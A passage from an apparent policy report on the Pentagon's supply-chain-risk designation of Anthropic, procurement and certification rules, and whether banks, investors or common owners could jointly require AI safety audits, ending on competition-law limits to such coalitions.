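On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats seemed inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential to national security.

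### The designation

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The agencies responsible for federal personnel and housing finance began cutting off Claude the same day.

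On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next day, Michael emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent security threat.

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions. One partner switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions could cost it multiple billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

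At a profit of 50 cents per dollar of sales, as in the earlier compliance calculation, losing the $100 million annual contract would cost Anthropic $50 million. If the wider ban also drove away customers who spend $3 billion a year, the loss would be about $1.5 billion, thirty times as much. Anthropic still refused. It said that giving up the two restrictions would undermine the purpose for which it was founded, so it may not have treated the decision as an ordinary commercial one.

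### Two courts disagree

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the designations. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Her decision left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

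The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. Records from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California show that Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose workings people can't readily inspect. Lin found the government's remaining claim, that it couldn't trust Anthropic, inadequate.

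The other designation is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and challenges to it go to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while the case proceeds. The court described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

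On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account, explains that this law also covers a supplier that may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic could influence what the model would do because it had trained the model and could supply updated versions. The majority required no malicious motive, and ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes it as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

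Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading seems more sensible, because every developer trains its own models and can supply new versions. If that ability is enough to justify the designation, the Pentagon could call almost any developer a risk after a contract dispute.

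### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that the contract permits "all lawful purposes", subject to law, operational requirements and safety protocols. OpenAI also kept some protections:

- It provides its models only through the cloud, and doesn't install them on devices that might operate as autonomous weapons.
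- It runs its own safety software, including classifiers, which are programs that detect forbidden uses.
- It set three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*.

Two of these red lines resemble the restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop, but they may be weaker. SQ Magazine reports that the contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. If that requirement were removed, the protection might no longer apply.

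The Decoder says it was unclear why the Pentagon accepted these limits from OpenAI and not from Anthropic. One explanation is that OpenAI agreed that the law decides which uses are allowed. Another is Lin's finding that the government wanted to punish Anthropic for its public criticism. Technical control is a poor explanation because OpenAI has more of it. OpenAI can update its classifiers while the Pentagon uses its models, but Anthropic couldn't alter a deployed model at all.

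OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and opposed the designation of its rival, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. The request is fair and also makes commercial sense, since common terms would stop a competitor from winning the Pentagon's business by offering fewer protections.

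By June the Pentagon was also testing models from Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). These tests don't show what restrictions either company accepted.

The dispute is therefore only partial evidence that a dominant buyer can produce common terms. The Pentagon adopted one policy for all suppliers, and OpenAI accepted the policy's central phrase. But OpenAI attached its own conditions, and Anthropic gave up the work rather than accept the policy. A common standard also requires a common test of compliance, and the Pentagon's suppliers had none.

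### Where the dispute stands

About 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models by 10 September, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). Officials expected to move the rest by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). So even a buyer with several willing suppliers needed more than six months to switch, and a bank that threatens to leave a developer should allow for this delay.

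The designation remains in force for Pentagon work, but it doesn't ban Anthropic from the whole government. Military contractors can use Claude in their other business. For covered contracts, they may have to find out where they use it, report this to the government, and stop using it if the Pentagon tells them to. A bank could ask its software firm for similar promises, but it would have to negotiate each one.

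In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan account, Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He complained that Anthropic's terms prohibited weapons development and battlefield management. Those prohibitions sound much broader than the two restrictions in the court record.

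Other parts of the government still want Anthropic's products. Claude Mythos 5.2 became available in Amazon's cloud for US government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Public-sector cybersecurity teams must pass Anthropic's checks before they can use it, as private users must.

The designation could also discourage developers from adopting safeguards. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company could keep a commitment to safety if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. This risk seems greatest for safeguards that limit military use. An audit of how a developer protects its model weights wouldn't stop the Pentagon from doing anything, so a developer could probably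 satisfy both the banks and the Pentagon.

The government's ordinary security checks support this. Anthropic passed an 18-month review before it was cleared for classified work. It also got approval under FedRAMP, a federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. These checks cover only some of a developer's safety practices, but they are more like the bank's audit than Hegseth's demand is.

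### Rules for buying AI across the US government

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, has issued three important memoranda on AI under President Trump.

*M-25-21* (2025) covers how agencies use AI. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, an agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. The agency has these duties even if it bought the system, so it needs information from the supplier.

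*M-25-22* (2025) requires agencies buying AI to protect government data, avoid dependence on one supplier, and generally prevent suppliers from using non-public government data to train commercial models without permission. Contracts should also require notice before a supplier adds new AI features. The memorandum excludes national security systems, so it didn't apply to the Pentagon's main dispute with Anthropic.

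*M-26-04* (2025) implements an order by Trump that tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers must provide basic documents, including an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model, and offer a way for users to report problems. Agencies can ask for more detail about training and evaluations.

These memoranda mostly help agencies buy a useful product and avoid harming the people it affects. None of them sets a common frontier safety standard. They don't require every developer to test for dangerous biological capabilities, protect its weights to a particular level, or control its internal use of unreleased models.

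In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many agencies, published a draft clause that would go further in some respects. It would let agencies use an AI system for any lawful government purpose, require reports of security incidents, and make the seller responsible for the underlying AI provider's compliance. The last provision resembles the flow-down clause the bank needs. But technology trade groups objected to the draft's breadth, and allowing any lawful use would weaken developers' restrictions in the same way as the Pentagon's demand.

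Developers have competed hard for federal customers. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their services to agencies for $1, and Google charged less than 50 cents per agency. They presumably hoped officials would keep using the products when prices rose. At these prices, a developer would lose almost no revenue if the government stopped buying, though it might still accept conditions to protect future sales and its reputation.

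### Cybersecurity certification at the Pentagon

The Pentagon has more experience enforcing a detailed standard in cybersecurity. It uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, to check whether contractors protect government information on their own systems.

| Level | Information it protects | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 basic safeguards | The contractor, every year |
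| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 requirements | The contractor or an outside assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | Sensitive information that needs stronger protection | The 110 requirements plus 24 stricter ones | Government assessors, every three years |

The programme exists partly because self-certification worked badly. From the end of 2017, many defence contractors had to meet the 110 requirements, but the Pentagon mostly relied on their own statements that they did. Its inspector general examined ten contractors in 2019 and found that they didn't consistently follow the rules. Some of the problems were basic, such as weak passwords and missing multifactor authentication.

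The defence contractor MORSECORP, for example, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told it in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but it didn't correct the record until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the resulting case. One prosecuted company isn't typical, but the bank should notice that the company and the consultant reached such different scores on the same 110 questions.

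Outside checks are expensive. The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $105,000 over three years on an outside Level 2 assessment and the related paperwork, compared with about $37,000 if it assessed itself. Neither figure includes the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, which already applied to contractors.

Purchasing requirements also take a long time to introduce. The Pentagon announced CMMC in 2019, simplified it in 2021, and began adding it to contracts in November 2025, mostly with self-assessments. More contracts will require Level 2 assessments by outside assessors from November 2026, Level 3 follows in 2027, and the programme should apply fully from November 2028. Frontier developers release many generations of models in nine years, so an AI standard that took this long would be badly out of date.

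The number of companies involved explains some of the delay. The Pentagon expected more than 76,000 companies to need an outside Level 2 assessment. If 100 assessment firms shared the work evenly, each would have to complete more than 250 assessments a year. There are few frontier developers, so an AI programme would need far fewer assessors, but those assessors would need rarer skills and much deeper access to each company.

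### CSET's lessons for AI

CSET draws on the history of cybersecurity purchasing rules to recommend that, when buying AI, the government sort systems by risk and require audits only for those whose risk justifies the cost. It says outside auditors could make up for the government's shortage of expertise, but officials should make the final decision on approval.

It also recommends training purchasing staff, creating a government centre of expertise, and using contracts to make suppliers report AI incidents. Agencies could then share the reports to help each other avoid similar incidents. Banks could copy this fairly easily if their contracts let them share the reports.

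Login controls are easier to audit than a model's safety, so CSET's advice about audits would work best at first for model-weight security, access controls and incident reporting. CSET also sorts individual systems by risk and potential impact, so buyers that want safeguards across a developer's whole organization would need to assess the developer as well.

### Europe and California

In 2025, the EU published updated model clauses for public purchases of AI, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. A city that buys software to assess benefit claims could attach the high-risk version to its contract. That version covers risk management, data quality, records, human oversight and cybersecurity, and lets the city audit compliance.

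The clauses save each city the work of writing its own and give suppliers similar requirements across Europe. But public bodies can choose whether to use them, so a supplier may face all of them in one city and none in another. The clauses also cover only the system a city buys, not the developer's wider practices. Constantin notes that the EU's AI Act excludes defence, so European armed forces would need another source of requirements.

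Under its purchasing rules, California asks suppliers to disclose generative AI in their products and requires state agencies to assess its risks before buying. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to develop certifications in which suppliers would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The order also lets California make its own judgement about companies that the federal government calls supply-chain risks, so a developer that loses federal contracts may keep its contracts with the state.

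These purchasing rules deal mainly with product-level harms. California regulates frontier developers more directly through a separate 2025 law that requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law applies whether or not the state buys their models, so developers can't avoid it by giving up a state contract.

### What companies can copy

The government methods that companies can copy most easily are using the same clauses in many contracts, publishing requirements well before a purchase, and paying for outside checks where a supplier's own report isn't reliable. CMMC gave contractors a detailed list of requirements and several years to prepare. Hegseth, by contrast, gave Anthropic three days to accept terms it had already refused, which helped turn a negotiation into a lawsuit.

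Companies don't have the Pentagon's legal power to exclude a supplier from other companies' work, and even that power didn't make Anthropic comply. The Pentagon got what it wanted by replacing Anthropic. Replacing a supplier is enough for a buyer that only needs a product, but it wouldn't enforce a safety standard, because a developer that lost the banks' business could still leave its weights poorly protected and sell to everyone else.

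A standard that depends on one government can also change at the next election. In March 2024 the Biden administration's purchasing guidance encouraged agencies to ask developers of powerful general-purpose models for safety test results. CSET built its recommendations partly on that guidance. Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025, and OMB replaced the guidance that April. By early 2026 the Pentagon was using its contracts to remove developers' restrictions.

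CMMC lasted much longer. It began in Trump's first term, survived changes under Biden and entered contracts in Trump's second. One likely reason is that the Pentagon wrote it into formal regulations, which are slower to repeal than a memorandum. Both parties also support protecting military information from foreign hackers, which may not be true of frontier AI safety.

A coalition of companies could be more stable than one government, even if each company is just as likely to drop its safety condition. Suppose every buyer has a 10% chance each year of doing so permanently. A standard that depends on one buyer has a 59% chance of lasting five years. If twenty banks decide independently and the standard needs only ten of them, it has about an 85% chance.

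In practice the banks' decisions wouldn't be fully independent, since they have the same regulators and could face pressure from the same president. Including buyers from several countries would reduce this risk. The coalition could also use a standard that an independent body maintains, so that the standard stays in place if a bank leaves.

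## Can investors with stakes in rival developers require the same safeguards of each?

An investor that owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic could ask each for the same audit without forming a coalition, whereas twenty banks would have to find one another, agree on a standard and trust each other to keep to it. Several investors hold stakes in both companies, and some have invested far more than any bank spends on AI. But few of them have much say over how either company operates.

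### Who owns stakes in rival developers?

The biggest investors with stakes in rival developers are technology companies that also sell to those developers. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) lists new investments of $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Amazon was already a major backer of Anthropic. Asianet Newsable estimated that after Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, Amazon would own about 14.7% of Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, about 13.7%.

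Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth $135 billion in November 2025, according to StartupCafe's *Startup-ul AI Anthropic ajunge să valoreze 350 miliarde dolari*. That month Microsoft also agreed to invest in Anthropic. A year later, seven suppliers committed $26 billion to Anthropic alongside its public share sale. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic's anchor investors?* reports that Google and Nvidia promised $10 billion each, and that TSMC's board approved up to $500 million each for Anthropic and OpenAI.

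Some financial investors also back both companies. Coatue Management and Sequoia Capital, which have put billions of dollars into Anthropic, joined OpenAI's latest funding round, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). MGX, an investment fund backed by Abu Dhabi's government, also joined the round, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. It had also taken part in Anthropic's February 2026 round.

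| Owner | In OpenAI | In Anthropic | Other interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion committed, about 6% | About 14.7% | Sells computing to both and has its own models |
| Microsoft | Valued at $135 billion in November 2025 | Up to $5 billion agreed in 2025, and $1 billion in 2026 | Sells computing to both and has its own models |
| Alphabet | None reported | About 13.7% | Owns Google DeepMind and sells computing to Anthropic |
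| Nvidia | $30 billion committed, about 3.5% | Up to $10 billion agreed in 2025, and $10 billion in 2026 | Sells chips to developers and owns part of xAI |
| TSMC | Up to $500 million approved | $500 million | Manufactures advanced chips |
| Coatue | Amount not disclosed | $4.75 billion | Mainly the value of its investments |
| Sequoia | Amount not disclosed | $3 billion | Mainly the value of its investments |

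The percentages for OpenAI are rough, since they divide each commitment by the company's $852 billion valuation in March 2026.

Millions of ordinary savers are also becoming common owners through index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) cites an estimate that by the end of the year such funds will buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered. Many of these funds already own shares in Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia.

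### Conditions that investors already set

Investors attach detailed conditions to their money, but the known ones are mostly commercial. The best evidence is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a study by US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff. FTC staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, using internal documents up to September 2024 and public information up to January 2025. They removed or combined many details to protect business secrets, so it often isn't clear which company had which right.

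The developers agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had reportedly committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Later deals followed the same pattern. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft when Microsoft and Nvidia promised it up to $15 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic to Draw $15 Bn from Microsoft, Nvidia*.

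At least one partnership went further and effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model independently before launching it on its partner's cloud. A developer that accepts such a clause has already let an investor influence when it releases a model. It could also agree to wait until an auditor had examined the model, though that would probably cost it more.

Some investors also had the right to advise the developer's executives, receive advance notice of important decisions, and see confidential figures on its finances and performance. At least one partnership let the companies place engineers in each other's teams. Like an embedded evaluator, such an engineer might notice an untested model in use. But the FTC staff warn that investors could use this access to improve their own competing products, so a developer has good reason to limit it.

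### What founders, trustees and a foundation leave to investors

Investors can't change Anthropic by voting unless the founders agree. The seven founders' company holds one share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the votes through personal holdings, Financial Express reports, which brings the founders' total to roughly 61%. They could therefore reject an outside audit even if every other shareholder voted for it.

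Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. Founder control would end if fewer than three founders remained at the company for 90 consecutive days, followed by a 450-day transition. The trust's power over the board doesn't depend on whether founder control ends.

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. The foundation's shares and rights to shares in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so even an investor with a very large stake can't take over the board by buying more shares.

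These arrangements are supposed to let the companies put their missions ahead of profit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes Anthropic's warning that its decisions may conflict with its financial interests. The founders and trustees may therefore resist investors who want more safety as easily as those who want less.

**Votes and board seats** are investors' weakest means of requiring safeguards. Amazon's and Google's main holdings in Anthropic are shares that normally carry no votes. According to International Business Times, these shares generally gain votes only when the owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so if Amazon sold its shares, the buyer would get the votes. Microsoft had a non-voting seat at OpenAI's board meetings but gave it up in 2024.

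Investors can keep information rights even when founders control the company, because those rights come from a contract. An investor could ask for the full audit report as a condition of investing, and one with stakes in several developers could ask each for the same report. It could then see which developer had weaker safeguards, though the reports alone wouldn't oblige that developer to improve.

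**Listing disclosures** also remain. Anthropic's filing for its share sale has about 94 pages of risks, including a warning that it might not be able to insure against a catastrophic AI incident. As a listed company, it must keep reporting important risks, and investors can sue if its statements are misleading. But a clear warning usually makes a company harder to sue if the danger occurs, so it can protect the developer more than anyone else.

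**Conditions in a funding round** are more promising, since an investor can negotiate them before it pays. SoftBank invested its latest $30 billion in OpenAI in three payments of $10 billion, in April, July and October 2026, according to Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). An investor could make each payment depend on an audit of the developer's weight security and its internal use of unreleased models, and could offer a rival developer money on the same terms.

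No 2026 funding round is publicly known to have included such a condition, though most investment contracts are private. Investors may dislike it because enforcing it could reduce the value of their own shares. SoftBank's stake of about 13% in OpenAI is worth roughly $160 billion at the latest valuation. If withholding a payment reduced OpenAI's value by 5%, SoftBank would lose about $8 billion. OpenAI might therefore doubt that SoftBank would withhold the money over a late audit.

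**Refusing to invest** is most effective when the developer can't easily replace the money. Anthropic raised its share price above its first proposed range and still sold 980 million shares, so it could have replaced most of the investors who stayed away. Amazon and Google would be harder to replace. PitchBook (2026) points out that they are Anthropic's largest investors and also its largest sources of revenue, so if either withdrew, it would hurt Anthropic's sales as well as its funding.

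### Why an owner of many companies might care about harm

When a developer leaves out a safeguard, its shareholders may save money, but some of them also own companies that could suffer as a result. Hansen and Lott argue in *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers* (1996) that an investor who owns many companies should want each one to consider the damage it does to the others, because the investor's wealth depends on all of them. Condon applies this argument to climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020). She argues that large asset managers have a financial reason to press oil companies to cut emissions, because climate damage would reduce the value of their other investments.

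In a hypothetical example, an AI developer could spend $1 billion to isolate its experimental models better. This would prevent $8 billion of expected damage, of which $3 billion would fall on other listed companies and the rest on households, governments and organisations such as hospitals.

- An index fund owns 2% of the developer and 2% of every other listed company. The safeguard costs it $20 million and saves it $60 million, so it should support the safeguard.
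- A venture capital firm owns 5% of the developer and none of the companies that would suffer. The safeguard costs it $50 million and saves it nothing.
- A cloud provider owns 15% of the developer and would itself suffer $200 million of the damage. The safeguard costs it $150 million and saves it $200 million, so it should support the safeguard too.

The index fund has a stronger financial reason to act than any of the banks in the earlier examples, because it bears a share of all their losses. But this incentive doesn't account for the $5 billion of damage to people and organisations in which the fund has no stake.

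The fund's manager also has much less to gain than its savers. If the manager charges a fee of 0.05% a year, the $40 million net gain brings it an extra $20,000 a year, which is too little to pay a lawyer to negotiate the audit, let alone an expert to read it.

The same theory can also give investors a reason to oppose safeguards. Suppose a stricter rule delays a new model by several months. The developer loses $2 billion in profit, and other listed companies lose $6 billion because they would have used the model to cut their costs or sold chips to run it. The index fund now loses $160 million to avoid $60 million of damage. The more a diversified investor expects AI to help the rest of its portfolio, the more it expects to lose from any delay.

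Chip makers have an especially clear reason to dislike delay. Nvidia owns stakes in several rival developers and also sells them the chips they use to train larger models. Asianet Newsable's *Google, Nvidia, AMD And Others To Invest $26B In Anthropic Alongside IPO* notes concerns about this kind of circular financing, in which a supplier's investment can return to it as sales. Requiring better weight security wouldn't hurt Nvidia much, but requiring developers to train fewer models until they had finished their safety tests could cost it a lot of revenue.

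Nvidia could enforce a condition more easily than most investors because it also supplies chips, which are scarce. Jing worries that Nvidia could favour developers in which it has invested, although she says there is no public evidence that it has done so. In principle, Nvidia could instead give priority to developers that passed a common audit. Doing so would risk angering its biggest customers, and the arrangement might count as abuse under competition law even if Nvidia's intentions were good.

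Investors may also be less careful during a boom. Tomei and colleagues argue that λ, the measure of how much someone dislikes risk, is low during AI hype. If λ fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in the earlier example, the extra amount the bank would pay for the steadier model would fall from $2 million a year to $400,000. An investor with a similarly low λ would place very little value on a developer reducing its risks, just when developers are raising the most money.

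### Common ownership and competition

A common owner has another reason to accept a delay. Suppose one developer loses $850 million of profit because it holds back a model for testing, and 80% of that profit goes to its rival. An investor that owns 5% of the first developer alone loses $42.5 million. An investor that owns 5% of both loses only $8.5 million, because its stake in the rival gains $34 million.

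Common owners therefore seem likely to support caution. But they would also lose little if a developer raised its prices and some of its customers moved to the rival. An owner that wants developers to race less for the sake of safety may also want them to compete less on price, which would raise prices for customers such as the bank.

In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), Azar, Schmalz and Tecu looked for this effect among US airlines, where the same few asset managers owned large stakes in competing companies. They compared ticket prices on each route with a measure that combined the airlines' market shares with the overlap between their shareholders. They found that prices were about 3–7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. They also found higher prices when they used only the changes in ownership that followed a merger the airlines hadn't caused,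 between two asset managers.

Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone disagreed in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). They found that the link between common ownership and prices came from the market shares used to measure common ownership, not from who owned or controlled the airlines. Market shares can change for the same reasons as prices. If one airline leaves a route, for example, the others gain market share and can charge more, whoever their shareholders are.

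The critics' objection is serious, and the airline evidence doesn't settle whether common owners weaken competition. If they don't, index funds are unlikely to make AI developers safer merely by owning all of them, and would have to ask for specific safeguards. If they do, developers might feel less pressure to release models quickly, but they wouldn't necessarily spend the extra time on safety tests.

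### Investors acting together

There is better evidence that investors can get companies to change by asking openly. *Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2026) studies joint efforts by investors to influence companies on environmental and social issues, coordinated by the Principles for Responsible Investment, an international investor network.

The study covers 31 projects and 1,654 engagements by 224 investors, according to *Coordinated engagements*, Altiorem's summary of the research. In an engagement, a group of investors presses a company for a particular change. The Kellogg School of Management (2025) reports that each engagement involved 26 investors on average and lasted about two years. In 15 of the projects, some investors led and the others supported them.

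On average, 52.7% of the engagements succeeded. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Coordinated engagements* reports that having a leader raised the success rate by about 23–31%. If that is a proportional increase over the average, the rate with a leader would be roughly 65–69%. Leaders did better when they came from the same country as the company, so a US pension fund might be a good choice to lead an approach to OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies also performed better financially after engagements with a leader, but not after those without one.

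These results suggest that investors can reduce free riding by choosing one of them to lead. They don't prove that leadership caused all of the difference, because investors may volunteer to lead when they expect to succeed. Counting successes also doesn't measure how much a company reduced its harm, since investors may ask for easy changes.

Getting every developer to accept a common standard is harder than getting one to agree. If each of three developers had an independent 52.7% chance of agreeing, all three would agree about 15% of the time. With a leader and a 67% chance for each, this rises to about 30%. The true chance could be higher, since a developer may accept more readily once a rival has. It could also be much lower, because most companies don't have founders with 61% of the votes, and some investor coalitions have since faced lawsuits.

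Shareholder votes on AI have so far dealt mostly with disclosure. In 2024, a proposal for a report on Apple's use of AI and its ethical guidelines won about 37.5% of the vote, and a similar proposal at Netflix won about 43%. Both failed, although this was high support for proposals that management opposed. If they had passed, the result would probably have been a report from each company, not a requirement to meet a standard.

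In 2025 and most of 2026, investors couldn't use the public-company proposal process at OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither had listed its shares. They could use it at companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. But Alphabet's founders have enough votes to defeat any proposal they dislike, as does Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. Anthropic's new shareholders may have to wait before submitting a proposal, because the federal rule as it stood in 2025 required an investor to have held $25,000 of shares for a year, or a smaller amount for longer.

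Shareholders can warn a company about a problem even when they lose the vote. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had raised the issue at annual meetings for years. Those shareholders were right about the financial risk, but their votes didn't prevent the payment.

### Rivals that funded one supplier

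Chip makers have shown that rivals can jointly pay for something they all need. In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung depended on ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print circuits onto silicon. ASML wanted to develop machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print smaller circuits, and others that handle wafers, the discs from which chips are cut, that are 450 millimetres wide instead of the standard 300.

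ASML invited its largest customers to share the cost. Intel bought 15% of the company, TSMC 5% and Samsung 3%, for a total of about €3.85 billion. They also committed about €1.4 billion to its research over five years. Their shares normally carried no votes, and ASML remained free to sell the new machines to any chip maker.

Extreme ultraviolet machines took longer than expected but became essential for making the most advanced chips. ASML shelved the larger wafers when the industry lost interest. Other chip makers benefited without investing, but the three that invested still had good reason to, because they couldn't have built the machines themselves.

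The programme suggests that rival AI developers and their investors could jointly fund some safety work, such as a laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities or research into better ways to protect model weights, and let everyone use the results. But ASML already wanted to develop these machines, and its investors expected to profit from using them. An AI safety standard may require a developer to do something it would rather avoid, to benefit people who will never pay the developer for it.

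Anthropic's $26 billion deal with seven suppliers also combined investments by rivals in shares without normal voting rights. However, the suppliers agreed to buy "severally and not jointly", according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*, so each is responsible only for its own purchase. The deal isn't known to include shared research or a safety standard. One per cent of the $26 billion would have covered the earlier example's $12 million yearly audit for more than twenty years.

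### How investors helped to restore Sam Altman

OpenAI's investors showed in November 2023 that they could influence a company without controlling its board. On 17 November the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. It was the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, and it didn't have to answer to investors. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

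Investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. Microsoft offered jobs to him, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also had money at stake, since the investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman was chief executive again and most of the old board had gone.

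Microsoft could make a believable threat because it could do without OpenAI. The FTC study quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying during the crisis, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". Microsoft also had rights to use OpenAI's technology. Still, it couldn't have hired a whole company against the employees' wishes, so their threat probably mattered more than the investors' money.

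A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that concerns about product safety hadn't caused it. As far as anyone has shown, then, investors didn't overturn a safety decision. But they demanded Altman's return while the board was still refusing to explain its reasons in detail, so they might have done the same if safety had been the cause. They wanted to protect a valuable company, and its employees wanted the same thing. Employees might be less helpful to an investor that asked for a costly audit, unless many of them were already worried about safety.

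Investors' influence now also depends on how badly each developer needs money. Anthropic's $230 billion in cash lets it turn down an investor whose conditions it dislikes. OpenAI is in a weaker position. According to Nairametrics, it had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but cut its target to $15–20 billion and accepted $1.25 trillion.

At the lower valuation, OpenAI has to give investors about 1.2% of the company for $15 billion, instead of about 1.07%. The difference is worth roughly $1.6 billion, enough to pay for eight years of audits and the changes they require, at the hypothetical cost of $200 million a year. Investors could evidently get a concession of that size from OpenAI, and the one they are known to have got was a lower price.

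## Does competition law let buyers or investors act together?

An investor acting alone can ask OpenAI for a safety audit with little risk under competition law, and so can the bank when it asks its three developers. The legal risk starts when several banks or investors agree on what they will do if a developer refuses. Buyers need that kind of agreement to overcome free riding. If four buyers each sign only on condition that the other three do, they solve that problem, but their agreement is also the first thing a plaintiff would have to prove.

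### One buyer, several buyers and a standards body

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between companies, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It doesn't cover a decision a company makes alone. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a firm can generally choose whom it deals with and announce its conditions in advance. JPMorgan could therefore publish a rule that it will buy only from audited developers. If other banks each decide separately to copy the rule, they haven't agreed to anything. But a court could infer an agreement if it found emails in which the banks promised to adopt it together.

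If banks agree not to buy from any developer that refuses an audit, lawyers call the agreement a group boycott. Working through a standards body falls between a boycott and each company acting alone. The body's members, who may be rivals, agree on a document that describes a good product or practice, and each company then decides for itself whether to require it.

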